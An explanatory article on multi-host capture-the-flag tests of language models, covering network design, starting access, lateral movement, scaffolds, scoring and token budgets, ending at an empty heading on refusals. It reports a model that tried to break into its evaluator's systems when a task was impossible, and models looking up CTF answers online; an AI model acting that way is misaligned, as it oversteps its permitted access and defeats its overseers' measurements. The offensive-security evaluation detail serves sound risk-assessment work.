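# Multi-host capture-the-flag tests of language models: root access, lateral movement and a flag on a second machine

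## What a multi-host capture-the-flag test asks of a model

A multi-host capture-the-flag test measures whether a language model can break into a small computer network and move through it. The tester builds a simulated network, connects the model to it and sets a goal, such as taking control of one machine, using it to reach a second and retrieving a secret string (the flag) stored there. Governments and AI developers run these tests to estimate how much of a real intrusion a model could carry out without a skilled person directing it.

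### The parts of a test

A host is a computer on a network, whether physical or simulated. The account in use determines what a person or program can do on a host. An ordinary account lets its user open some files and run some programs, while root access gives full administrative control. "Remote" root access means that the intruder gained it over the network. A foothold is the first point inside a network from which an intruder can act, and it often comes with only an ordinary account's rights. Privilege escalation means going from limited to greater rights on a host. Lateral movement means using access to one host to gain access to another.

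A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is any exercise that a participant passes by finding a secret string, called the flag. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, makes each flag an unguessable string, usually of random characters, and hides it in a file, in memory or elsewhere in the environment. A model that returns the right string has presumably gained access that only a successful intruder could get, and a program can check the answer by comparing the two strings. A cyber range is an isolated simulated network for security exercises, with or without flags.

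A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It is connected to the network by a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a machine, returns the results and keeps notes. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of single hacking challenges for models, describes the cycle as act, execute, update. The model writes a response containing a command, and the scaffold runs it, then adds the response and the output to the model's memory. The *Cybench* scaffold kept only the original instructions and the three most recent rounds, so a password found in round two was gone by round six unless the model had repeated it in the meantime.

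Testers measure the length of an attempt in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The token budget is the most a model may use in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 50 million tokens on its harder single challenges and 100 million on its ranges, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

### A two-host task, stage by stage

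In the smallest possible case, the network has a web server that the model can reach from where it starts and a file server that accepts connections only from inside the network. The flag is on the file server, where only an administrator can read it.

The model first finds out which services the web server exposes to outsiders and which of them look weak. This step, called reconnaissance, tests thoroughness and also judgement, because most of what a server offers is useless to an intruder. Yan's 2026 overview, *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, reports on a benchmark of 40 serious flaws in real web applications. When the model had no description of the flaw, too little exploration accounted for at least two thirds of the failures. Most of those runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the proportion may have changed.

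Next the model has to gain access by exploiting a weakness it suspects, which is the skill most single challenges test. When an attempt fails, the model also has to work out whether the idea was wrong or whether it made a mistake in the details before it tries something else.

Suppose the model now has an ordinary account on the web server. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders can often enter and explore a network with limited rights but need higher ones to achieve their goals. Obtaining root tests whether the model knows how operating systems divide up permissions and can spot where an administrator has divided them badly. If an ordinary account gives access to everything needed to reach the file server, the model can get the flag without root, so a tester who wants to measure privilege escalation has to design the test to require it.

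The next stage is discovery, in which the model must work out from the web server that a file server exists, what it is for and how to reach it. The model is not given the network's layout and has to infer it from partial evidence. Irregular calls this situational awareness, meaning the ability to analyse an environment, plan in it and react when it changes.

Next comes lateral movement, in which the model uses what it has gathered to get into the file server. Everything it does to this second host goes through the first. Some of the difficulty is the same as in the first break-in. The rest comes from having to connect facts, since the model may need something it saw an hour earlier and had no use for at the time.

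A model with access to the file server may still lack permission to read the flag, in which case it has to escalate its privileges a second time. The model also has to keep track of its goal, recognise the flag string and report it.

Many tests give the model initial access to the network. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended company networks where the intruder already has this access. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its ranges, Ghanem (2025) explained that there are many ways to get initial access and that the institute was more interested in what a model does afterwards. This choice is sensible, but success on such a range is not evidence that the model could have broken in from outside. Anyone comparing two results therefore needs to know where each run started.

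### Open-ended and applied

Tasks of this kind are often called "open-ended", meaning that the model gets the goal but not the steps for reaching it. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) describes OpenAI's normal setting for its range exercises, in which the model gets only the goal and a login key. Easier settings add a rough plan or part of a working solution.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that finding the route is only part of the difficulty, at least on the networks tested. Its hardest setting for attacks inside a network gives the model only the address of the entry point. Easier settings add the layout of the network and then the specific weaknesses. The best system tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold, solved 31.7 percent of these tasks, and 46.3 percent with more concrete hints. It still failed more than half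 of the tasks with those hints.

In an applied test, the model acts on running systems instead of answering questions about them. Ghanem recalls that in 2023 most evaluations of cyber ability were graded questions and answers. A model can describe lateral movement correctly and still fail when a connection drops or a program is an unexpected version. With running systems, the tester also doesn't have to foresee every solution. There are usually several ways into a network, so most benchmarks grade the outcome rather than the method, as Yan observes.

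### What the second host changes

A second machine makes a capture-the-flag (CTF) test meaningfully multi-host only when the model has to go through the first machine to reach it. If the model can reach the second machine, such as a file server, directly from the start, the test is two separate puzzles. Ghanem complained that a typical CTF runs on a handful of containers (lightweight simulated computers) in a flat network, where each container can reach all the others.

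The model also has to keep track of information it finds on one host and needs on another, perhaps hundreds of unrelated commands later. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written in late 2025, distinguishes this record-keeping from two related abilities, holding to a plan over thousands of interactions and recognising a dead end and turning back. A single short puzzle requires little of any of these three abilities.

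A model that never gets from the web server to the file server scores nothing on the file server, even if it could have done well there. If a task has six stages and a model gets through each with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finishes the whole task with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. At 0.7 per stage, the figure is about 12 percent. Real attempts don't follow this formula exactly, because a model can retry a stage and because a sloppy early stage can make later ones harder. Still, a modest weakness at each stage can make a model look almost incapable of the whole task.

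A failed run is therefore hard to interpret if the tester knows only that the model didn't return the flag. AISI had this problem with Cooling Tower, a range that tests attacks on industrial control equipment. In the April tests, Claude Mythos Preview didn't complete the range because it got stuck in the network's ordinary office computers, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A later version of the same model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

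One way around the problem is to test the steps of an attack separately. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) does this with 50 challenges, each targeting at least one bottleneck in an attack. The *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) includes a challenge built on a single lateral-movement technique, and GPT-4o captured its flag in at least one run. Separate tests show where a model is weak, and a model that fails an early step can still show skill at later ones. But a lateral-movement challenge places the model where lateral movement is the solution, so it doesn't test whether the model would recognize this in a network, where it has other options and most are useless.

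The evidence is mixed on which ability models lacked when they did well on puzzles but badly on networks. In 2025 Irregular concluded that models were good at individual commands and weak at strategy. Yan's account of MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each, partly contradicts this. Claude Sonnet 4 captured a critical asset in 3 of the 40 networks with the best earlier scaffold and in 37 with a scaffold called Incalmo. Incalmo lets the model choose among five broad actions, such as scanning or moving laterally, while specialised helper agents handle the detailed commands and other components keep track of the network. When the researchers took away the broad actions, success fell to zero. The model could apparently plan an intrusion well enough when other parts of the scaffold handled the commands and tracked the network.

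That result concerns models from 2025, and newer ones need less help. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of such networks without the custom toolkit. A score on a multi-host test still reflects both the model and its scaffold.

### From contests to networks

Capture-the-flag tasks began as contests between people, and the DEF CON hacking conference has held them since 1996. *What is Capture The Flag?* (2016), by Legitimate Business Syndicate, organisers of the DEF CON contest, distinguishes two popular formats. In attack/defense games, the flags are on systems that an opposing team controls. In jeopardy-style games, the organisers post a list of generally independent challenges, and teams earn points for each one they solve. This independence keeps a large contest stable and its scoring simple. It also made jeopardy challenges easy to turn into tests for language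 models, which is largely why those tests began as collections of separate puzzles.

In Cybench, the best known of them, Zhang and colleagues took 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and measured each task's difficulty by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without step-by-step guidance, none of the eight models they tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. They acknowledged that a CTF typically demonstrates one skill in a self-contained way, but thought well-chosen CTFs could stand in for real hacking.

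Scores on Cybench rose quickly. Irregular puts the top score at 10 percent in early 2024 and 82 percent in November 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic's strongest models solved every challenge the company ran. No model could complete the expert-level challenges in AISI's own suite before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts.

By then, testers had begun to build networks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) covered tests ranging from standalone challenges to simulated networks, and reported that the models struggled to stick to a long plan when they hit an unexpected obstacle. AISI moved from questioning models in chat to CTFs and then to ranges such as The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI argued that even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many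 hosts.

Evaluators still use single challenges. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* (2026) argues that benchmarks the best models have nearly solved remain useful for confirming that a model has reached a given level, detecting a loss of ability between versions and comparing smaller models, but are poor at finding the upper limit of the strongest models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, relies on 50 of Irregular's challenges. It treats a high score on them as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model would help a real attacker, partly because each challenge is isolated from the rest.

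## Designing the test network

The designer's choices in a multi-host test determine what a pass means, but few of them are visible in the final score. AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published in June 2026, is a good example because they documented most of their choices. One part of the benchmark tests attacks on single web applications. The multi-host part has eight simulated company networks with 156 hosts in total, and the model has to take control of as much of each network as it can.

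### Hosts and segments

How the designer connects the hosts matters more than how many there are. A realistic network is divided into subnets. Hosts in the same subnet can reach each other, but they can reach the next subnet only through particular machines. Each AgentCyberRange network has three to seven subnets, and only selected hosts belong to more than one. The model has to take over one of these hosts before it can reach the subnets beyond it.

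| Range | Hosts | On the intended route | Off the route | Subnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 23 | 6 | 17 | 6 |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| 7 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 8 | 19 | 6 | 13 | 4 |
| Total | 156 | 43 | 113 | 39 |

The number of hosts in a test network doesn't reliably indicate how long the attack is. Range 7 has three more hosts than Range 6, but its intended route passes through only three hosts, compared with five in Range 6. Anyone commissioning a test should ask for both the total number of hosts and the number on the intended route.

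In *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*, a review of existing benchmarks, Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues argue that a designer who must choose between more scenarios and more hosts per scenario should choose more hosts, because a scenario with few hosts leaves little to do after the first break-in. They cite an estimate that intruders spend 80 percent of their time on lateral movement, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a security vendor's 2016 white paper that is no longer online. Their own count of what benchmarks cover is better evidence. Of the six benchmarks they examined closely, two had no lateral movement, and in MHBench, which had the most, it made up only 11 percent of the tasks.

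The choice of operating system also limits what a pass shows. Ghanem criticized CTF challenges for running almost entirely on Linux servers, when company networks also contain Windows machines. AISI therefore builds its ranges from virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. These take more work than containers, but they let the designer mix operating systems, put firewalls between segments and install realistic monitoring. AgentCyberRange uses containers and leaves out attacks on Windows domains, the central account systems many companies use. A high score on it would be weak evidence that a model could attack a typical office network.

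Some designers now generate networks automatically. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes software that joins existing single-weakness environments into larger networks, and reports 1,148 such networks produced from 287 distinct attack chains. Ghanem doubts that automatic tools can produce a coherent story across hosts, such as a document on one machine that reveals the layout of another part of the network. Generated networks are useful for measuring how success changes with the length of the route, but a hand-built network is probably still the better test of whether a model can connect scattered facts.

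### Where the model starts

A test that starts the model with a foothold doesn't measure whether it can make the first break-in. If the designer also supplies a password, passing doesn't show that the model could have found one itself. The right starting access depends on the threat being tested. When AISI used an AI agent to attack a staging copy of one of its own systems, it gave the agent an ordinary researcher's access because it wanted to know what someone with such an account could reach.

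In Liu and colleagues' network tasks, the model gets only the addresses of one or more entry points and has to break into the first host itself. Their name for these tasks, "post-exploitation", can mislead because it refers to what an intruder does after getting in, and their introduction describes systems that use an initial foothold. In some ranges even the strongest systems got no further than the entry point.

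The starting position also includes what the model is told about the network. Liu and colleagues use three levels of information. Level 0 gives only the entry addresses, Level 1 adds the network map, and Level 2 adds specific weaknesses, such as published software flaws, misconfigurations or the location of leaked credentials.

Even at Level 0, the model gets help with some of the planning that a real intruder would have to do alone, although it is not given the route. The sample prompt advises against spending equal effort on every entry point, because some are hardened or decoys. It explains that the deeper hosts are reachable only through compromised ones, outlines a cycle of breaking in, looking around and moving on, and recommends taking many hosts before seeking root on any of them. The model also gets suitable tools with short instructions.

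### Planted and unplanted routes

In most ranges, the designer places weaknesses that form a route from the start to the goal. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from SpecterOps, which helped UK AISI build its ranges, advertises scenarios with "known completion paths" drawn from attacks the company's staff have carried out for clients. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that The Last Ones also has a deliberate attack path.

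Planting a route to the flag makes failure easier to interpret, because the tester knows that a way through existed and can see where the model left it. Success is less impressive, because someone arranged for the weaknesses to line up. A real network may have no such route, or one that depends on an oversight no test designer would think to include.

Some newer tests have no planted route. Zero Energy, a harder AISI range, also has stronger security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models that solved it found routes its designers had not placed there. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware without planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of its Hard challenges and none in the top tier, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Success on such a test is much stronger evidence of what a model could do to a real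 system, but failure is weaker evidence of inability because the tester may not know whether anyone could have succeeded.

Irregular takes a middle course in *CyScenarioBench* by planning several possible routes. Its designers study a real intrusion and identify the intruder's decisions and constraints. They turn these into an attack tree, a branching diagram of the ways to reach a goal and the conditions each step requires. Then they build a new network around the tree, so the logic comes from a real case but the layout is unfamiliar.

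CyScenarioBench has three levels of test. A task tests one skill, a path follows one branch of the tree, and a campaign offers several branches along with obstacles and uncertainty. If a model passes the separate tasks but fails the path that combines them, it probably has trouble linking the steps. Irregular acknowledges that its measures of how errors accumulate over a long run are still coarse, and that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and people in a real organisation.

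### Known and new weaknesses

A designer also has to decide whether the flaws should be publicly known. Known flaws test whether the model can recognise a vulnerable program and adapt published information to it, while new ones test whether it can find a flaw itself. The web part of AgentCyberRange has 56 published flaws, 18 that were not public and 36 that Liu and colleagues inserted. The hints for its internal networks rely heavily on published flaws.

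A test network with known flaws can be realistic. Missotten and colleagues cite industry reports that intruders often get in through known flaws, stolen credentials and phishing. But a published flaw may have appeared in a model's training data, so exploiting it shows less independent reasoning than finding a new one.

Real software can also contain weaknesses that the designer doesn't know about. During the web tests, models found valid flaws that were not on Liu and colleagues' list, including a previously unknown one in a widely used AI workflow program. The team checked these findings by hand and left them out of the main score. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but a model can then score low even if it found a more serious flaw than those on the list.

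### Decoys, defences and monitoring

Of the 156 hosts in AgentCyberRange, 113 are not on an intended route. Liu and colleagues call them decoys, though many are supporting services of the kind any company runs. Some ranges also contain honeypots, which are fake services meant to reveal intruders who touch them. Decoys test whether the model can decide which hosts are worth its time, and honeypots also test whether it is careful.

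The models spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. An experienced human tester would have prioritized hosts that looked exposed or likely to hold something useful. The models also triggered honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. Ghanem had argued for including this kind of clutter in the network. He said that long, dull reconnaissance makes a poor contest for human players but is probably where the differences between models and people matter most.

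Four of the eight ranges require the model to get past defensive software, such as a program that quarantines suspicious files. Some hosts restart periodically, so the model loses its access unless it has arranged a way back in. In some ranges, a simulated defender reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. The models handled some of these obstacles and could regain access after antivirus software removed it.

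The benchmark's scoring counts the hosts a model has taken and ignores any alarms it has set off, so a noisy run scores as well as a quiet one unless a defence stops it. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so completing it doesn't show that a model can avoid detection. Ghanem said that ability was probably the first thing he would want to check.

CyScenarioBench includes monitoring tools that respond to the model's actions. It also simulates employees who vary in how alert they are to manipulation. In some scenarios, the model has to find login details in a recorded meeting. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI defenders that change the network during the attack.

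### How AgentCyberRange checks and scores control

Liu and colleagues ask the model to write a small file, called a marker, on each host it takes over, rather than read a hidden flag. An ordinary account can write the marker for basic access, but the marker for root access must go in a directory that only an administrator can change. A program periodically checks the hosts for these files. Markers placed through the software that runs the simulation do not count.

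This method gives credit for partial progress and distinguishes ordinary access from root access on the same host. The model also can't earn credit by guessing or looking up a secret string. But a marker proves only that the model could write a file in that location. A flaw that allows only file-writing might satisfy the check without giving full control, so a careful judge would also read the record of the run.

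Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model paired with a scaffold, and ran each three times. The first three columns of figures below show averages over those runs, and the last shows the share of targets that a system took in at least one of the three runs at Level 0.

| System | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 0, any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
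| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max in Qwen Code | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 in Kimi Code | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 12.2% |

Liu and colleagues call both kinds of figure "Pass@3", marking one as an average and the other as a maximum. Only the maximum is pass@3 in the usual sense, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. GPT-5.5's average of 31.7 percent is the expected result of a single run, and the gap between that and its maximum of 43.9 percent shows how much its results varied. In one run on Range 1, for example, it attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made tool and failed, while in another it wrote its own attack program and took the host.

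GPT-5.5's score of 31.7 percent appears to be the share of individual targets it took across all eight networks, rather than the share of networks it completed. The single-run scores all correspond to whole numbers out of 41 (31.71 percent is 13 out of 41), which is close to the 43 hosts on the intended routes. A system could therefore reach 31.7 percent without completing any network.

The network map made surprisingly little difference. Averaged over the six systems, the share of targets taken in at least one run was the same at Levels 0 and 1, and 13.4 percentage points higher at Level 2. The map showed the models where the hosts were, but not which ones were weak or how to link them. The Claude Opus 4.7 figures need some caution because Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs that ended when the model refused to continue.

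The intended route began at a company wiki, where the model had to find credentials for a code repository. It then had to find a flaw in another application's source code, stored in that repository, to take the next host. Systems got into the wiki but did not search it thoroughly, so they never discovered the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed in the same way.

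These results are for models from the first half of 2026. Newer models may do much better, since GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Private and public tasks

Liu and colleagues released their networks and testing software publicly, so other researchers can repeat the work and look for errors. But later models may have seen the material in training or may find it online during a test. CAISI searched its own past evaluations and found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs and answers to CTF challenges. A high score on a public network is therefore most convincing when the model had no internet access and its training ended before the network's release.

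Irregular keeps the CyScenarioBench scenarios private for this reason. This makes a pass better evidence of reasoning, although the model may still remember the individual programs and flaws in the network. It also means outsiders have to trust Irregular's description of how hard and realistic the scenarios are.

Missotten and colleagues found that even public benchmarks often lack a detailed description of their networks. They suggest a standard summary, like the model cards published with new models. Private tests could have one too, since it can give the number of hosts, the starting access and the defences without revealing the route to the flag. AgentCyberRange could also use a clearer summary, because its table of networks lists seven subnets for Range 1 while the sample prompt for that range lists five.

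### Proving that the task can be solved

Testers need evidence that a task can be completed before they count a failure against a model. The most direct evidence is that a person has completed it without knowing the answer in advance. Public CTFs usually have this evidence because many people have already played them. Ghanem explained that AISI has had to recruit people to attempt its custom challenges. Human attempts also show how long a task takes, which helps testers compare networks. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that The Last Ones takes a human expert roughly 20 hours.

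A designer's own walkthrough is weaker evidence. Six security experts, each with more than five years' experience, helped to build AgentCyberRange, but someone who already knows the route can't easily judge whether a newcomer could find it. *RangeFactory* instead checks each network by running a complete attack through it, which confirms that the pieces work together. If AI agents carry out the attack, however, this check could favour networks that current agents can already handle.

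Skipping the check can create a security risk as well as waste a run. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve by misconfiguring it. The model kept looking for another way to get the flag, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Without an investigation, that run would have looked like an ordinary failure on a hard task. The tester should therefore repeat the check on the exact copy of the network that the model will face, because installing or resetting the network can introduce errors.

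The opposite error is an unintended shortcut. If someone forgets a firewall rule in the two-host example, the model may reach the file server directly and return the correct flag without any lateral movement. It should still get credit for breaking into the file server. A human tester who is free to try anything may find the gap before the model is tested.

Tightening the scoring to accept only the planned route would miss valid attacks that take another path. Liu and colleagues warn that their checks may already undercount such attacks. A better rule is to accept any route inside the network and record which one the model used.

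The model's starting account can also have more access than the designer intended. If an ordinary user account can read a backup of the file server, for example, the model can get the flag without root access or lateral movement. The tester couldn't tell this from the score, but can catch it by logging in with the starting account before the first run and checking which files, credentials and hosts it can reach.

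## Setting the conditions of a run

Once the network works, the tester has to choose the model's scaffold, tools, instructions and budget. These choices can determine whether the same model takes over the network or fails, so a score measures the model's performance under those conditions.

The right settings depend on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to find the most a model could do will equip it as well as possible, which evaluators call elicitation. Irregular ran each challenge in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* several times, with techniques meant to bring out the model's full ability. A tester tracking progress over several years may prefer a plain, fixed setup, even if it understates every model's ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives each model a simple scaffold and only 2.5 million tokens per task,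 because with more tokens the newest models succeed too often for the institute to measure their limits. Both choices are reasonable, but scores from the two kinds of test can't be compared with each other.

### A scaffold that turns plans into commands

The best evidence on scaffolds comes from Incalmo, a system that raised the number of simulated networks on which Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded from 3 to 37. In *Incalmo*, a project of Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first tested the system on ten networks of 25 to 50 hosts. They modelled one on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax, in which intruders moved from a web server to 48 databases, and another on the attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel network. The models had to copy data out of the networks or take over key hosts. The networks had only known kinds of weaknesses, and nobody defended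 them.

Without Incalmo, a model typed commands into an attacker's computer and read the output. With it, the model wrote short programs built from Incalmo's five broad actions: scanning, moving laterally, escalating privileges, searching a host for information and copying data out. The helpers that carried out these actions were conventional software, not language models. If the model chose to move to a certain host, a helper looked for a ready-made attack that fitted the host's weakness and ran it. Incalmo also kept a record of what the model had found and used it to work out which routes were open.

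With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, they fully compromised none, and Anthropic reports that the only partial success was when Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied a single file from one network. These figures are the best results from several models, each with five attempts of up to 75 minutes, so they don't show typical performance. Only Claude Haiku 3.5 reached every goal in all five attempts, and it did so only on the pipeline network.

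In the later version of their study, which used 40 networks, Singer and colleagues examined why models failed with an ordinary command line, even when an expert had helped write the prompt. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 percent of the models' actions were irrelevant to the attack. The models also got 6 to 41 percent of the relevant steps wrong, and they filled their memory with useless output. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths, all of which stayed in the model's memory.

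The team also removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. Without access to the records and route-finding, each model lost full or partial success on one to five networks. Without the five broad actions, the models failed completely, but that result is harder to interpret because they could choose only from 19 predefined low-level actions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse with those than with an ordinary command line. A scaffold usually raises a score, but it can lower one if it removes options the model would have used well.

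In another experiment, Singer and colleagues replaced the helper programs with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The attacks failed completely on the three networks they tried when they replaced every helper, but could still partly succeed on all three when they replaced only one, depending on which one. Sonnet 3.5 could apparently do many of the individual steps, but not reliably enough to complete them all in a row.

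How much credit the model deserves for the success with Incalmo is debatable. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind, and Singer and colleagues said they would limit the released library of attacks to weaknesses found in their test networks. The model had to decide where to go next, but not work out how to break in. The result is good evidence that models of that period could plan a route through a network, but much weaker evidence that they could have used the same toolkit against a company the researchers had never seen.

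### The same networks without the toolkit

Anthropic later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on nine of these networks without Incalmo. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model had a command line on a computer with standard, freely available security tools. It succeeded on a minority of the networks and made no progress on five. *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it copied out all the simulated personal data on the Equifax network in two of five attempts, while Claude Sonnet 3.5, released a little over a year earlier, had failed all five. Sonnet 4.5 immediately recognised a published flaw and wrote its own attack, work that Incalmo's helpers had done for earlier models.

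A tester who gave models only a command line in early 2025 would have reported that they could do almost nothing on networks like these. That was accurate for this setup, but it understated what the same models could do with a better scaffold. Within about a year, it was out of date even for models with only a command line. Under-equipped tests underestimate what models can do, which is more dangerous than overestimating it if the result informs a decision about risk.

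Anthropic took the five failures as a sign of a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to run an intrusion mostly by itself, and said this significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. The evidence doesn't quite support that, because weaker models using Incalmo had already got at least partway to their goals on nine of the original ten networks. The gap was in Sonnet 4.5 with standard tools, and attackers can use other tools. Anthropic warned in the same document that looser token limits, better scaffolds and more attempts might reveal a "sizable overhang" of ability its tests had missed.

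Someone commissioning a test can reduce this problem by asking for runs with both a plain scaffold and the best one available. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model still depends on help. If the difference is large, the plain score alone is poor evidence of what the model can't do.

### Tools and instructions

Better tools generally raise a score, because a model without a suitable tool has to write its own and can make mistakes doing so. Access to information generally raises scores too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of attacks on web applications in which the company withheld the source code, so the model had to probe the applications from outside. OpenAI also gave the model only the general goal, which made the test harder than the alternative instructions, which describe the weakness. Some hints help little, such as the network maps in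 AgentCyberRange.

Instructions about when to stop matter on a network with several targets, though they are easy to overlook. On four of Singer and colleagues' ten networks, models using Incalmo succeeded only partly, often because they quit after reaching one goal. The models could have seen from Incalmo's records that there were more paths to explore. An instruction to keep going might have turned some of these partial successes into full ones.

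Some evidence for this comes from outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, used five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the model to improve it or try something quite different. Counting the best answer instead of the first raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

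Repeated answers sometimes helped much more when the model was told whether each one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. In AISI's cyber tests, the model is also told whether it has completed the task, but not whether it is getting closer. With a long random flag, the effect is probably small because the model can't guess the string. Feedback could matter more on a network with decoy flags, where the model would learn that it needs to keep looking, whereas a real intruder has nobody to confirm that a stolen file was the right one.

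### Token and time budgets

In the main experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the token budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Such a total grows quickly because a model usually rereads its record of the run at every step. If the record is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 50 million tokens allows about 500 steps.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold needs some way to shorten the record of a long run if it is to use a large budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, the scaffold replaced older material with a summary written by the model whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. This keeps the run going, but the summary can omit a detail that is needed on a later host.

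Scores were still rising at AISI's limits of 50 million tokens for harder single tasks and 100 million for ranges. AISI found this on its ranges with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reports that AISI found it again with GPT-5.5 on both single tasks and ranges. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, reports that about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore gains about as much as going from 5 to 10 million, but uses five times as many extra tokens.

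A very small gain can count as "still rising", however. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on 71 single cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. They counted a model as improving if its score was growing by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. This equals a gain of 0.3 points over that doubling. With five attempts at each task, two late successes among 355 attempts would be enough. The finding shows that the token limits were below the models' ceiling, but not how far below.

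On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it had got as far as it could. The newest, Mythos Preview, had also levelled off, probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

The budget also affects comparisons between models, because newer ones make better use of extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports each model's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models, this was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which was 12 hours when AISI described the suite that May. Still, a reader who saw only the 2-hour figure would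 badly underestimate these models.

A tight token limit matters most on long tasks such as multi-host tests. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so five attempts of 20 million tokens each would all have failed, while one attempt with the same total of 100 million might have succeeded. In its April 2026 comparison, AISI ran GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on this range for only 10 million tokens. Their lack of a completed run is therefore weak evidence of what they could have done with ten times as many, though they may well have failed anyway.

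Some testers limit time or the number of steps instead. Singer and colleagues allowed 75 minutes, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds of interaction in its joint study with AISI. A time limit penalises a model that runs on a slow or busy server, and a limit on rounds penalises one that works in small steps. Either limit can make a model's score level off when the model could have gone further. A token limit is usually easier to compare across laboratories, although tokens don't cost the same for every model.

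At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100. Most of the expense comes from repeating many tasks many times. To help choose a token limit, Irregular proposes looking at cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. For example, ten attempts at $10 each with two successes cost $50 per success. Cost per success is high at very low limits because very short runs rarely succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

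The lowest point on that curve is a good setting for estimating what an attack would cost. It may be too low to show the most a model can do, because the model may solve a few hard tasks only after a lot of wasteful spending. To measure that maximum, AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether more tokens still let a model solve new tasks. Low budgets are also useful because they show what an attacker with little money could achieve.

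### Refusals and safeguards

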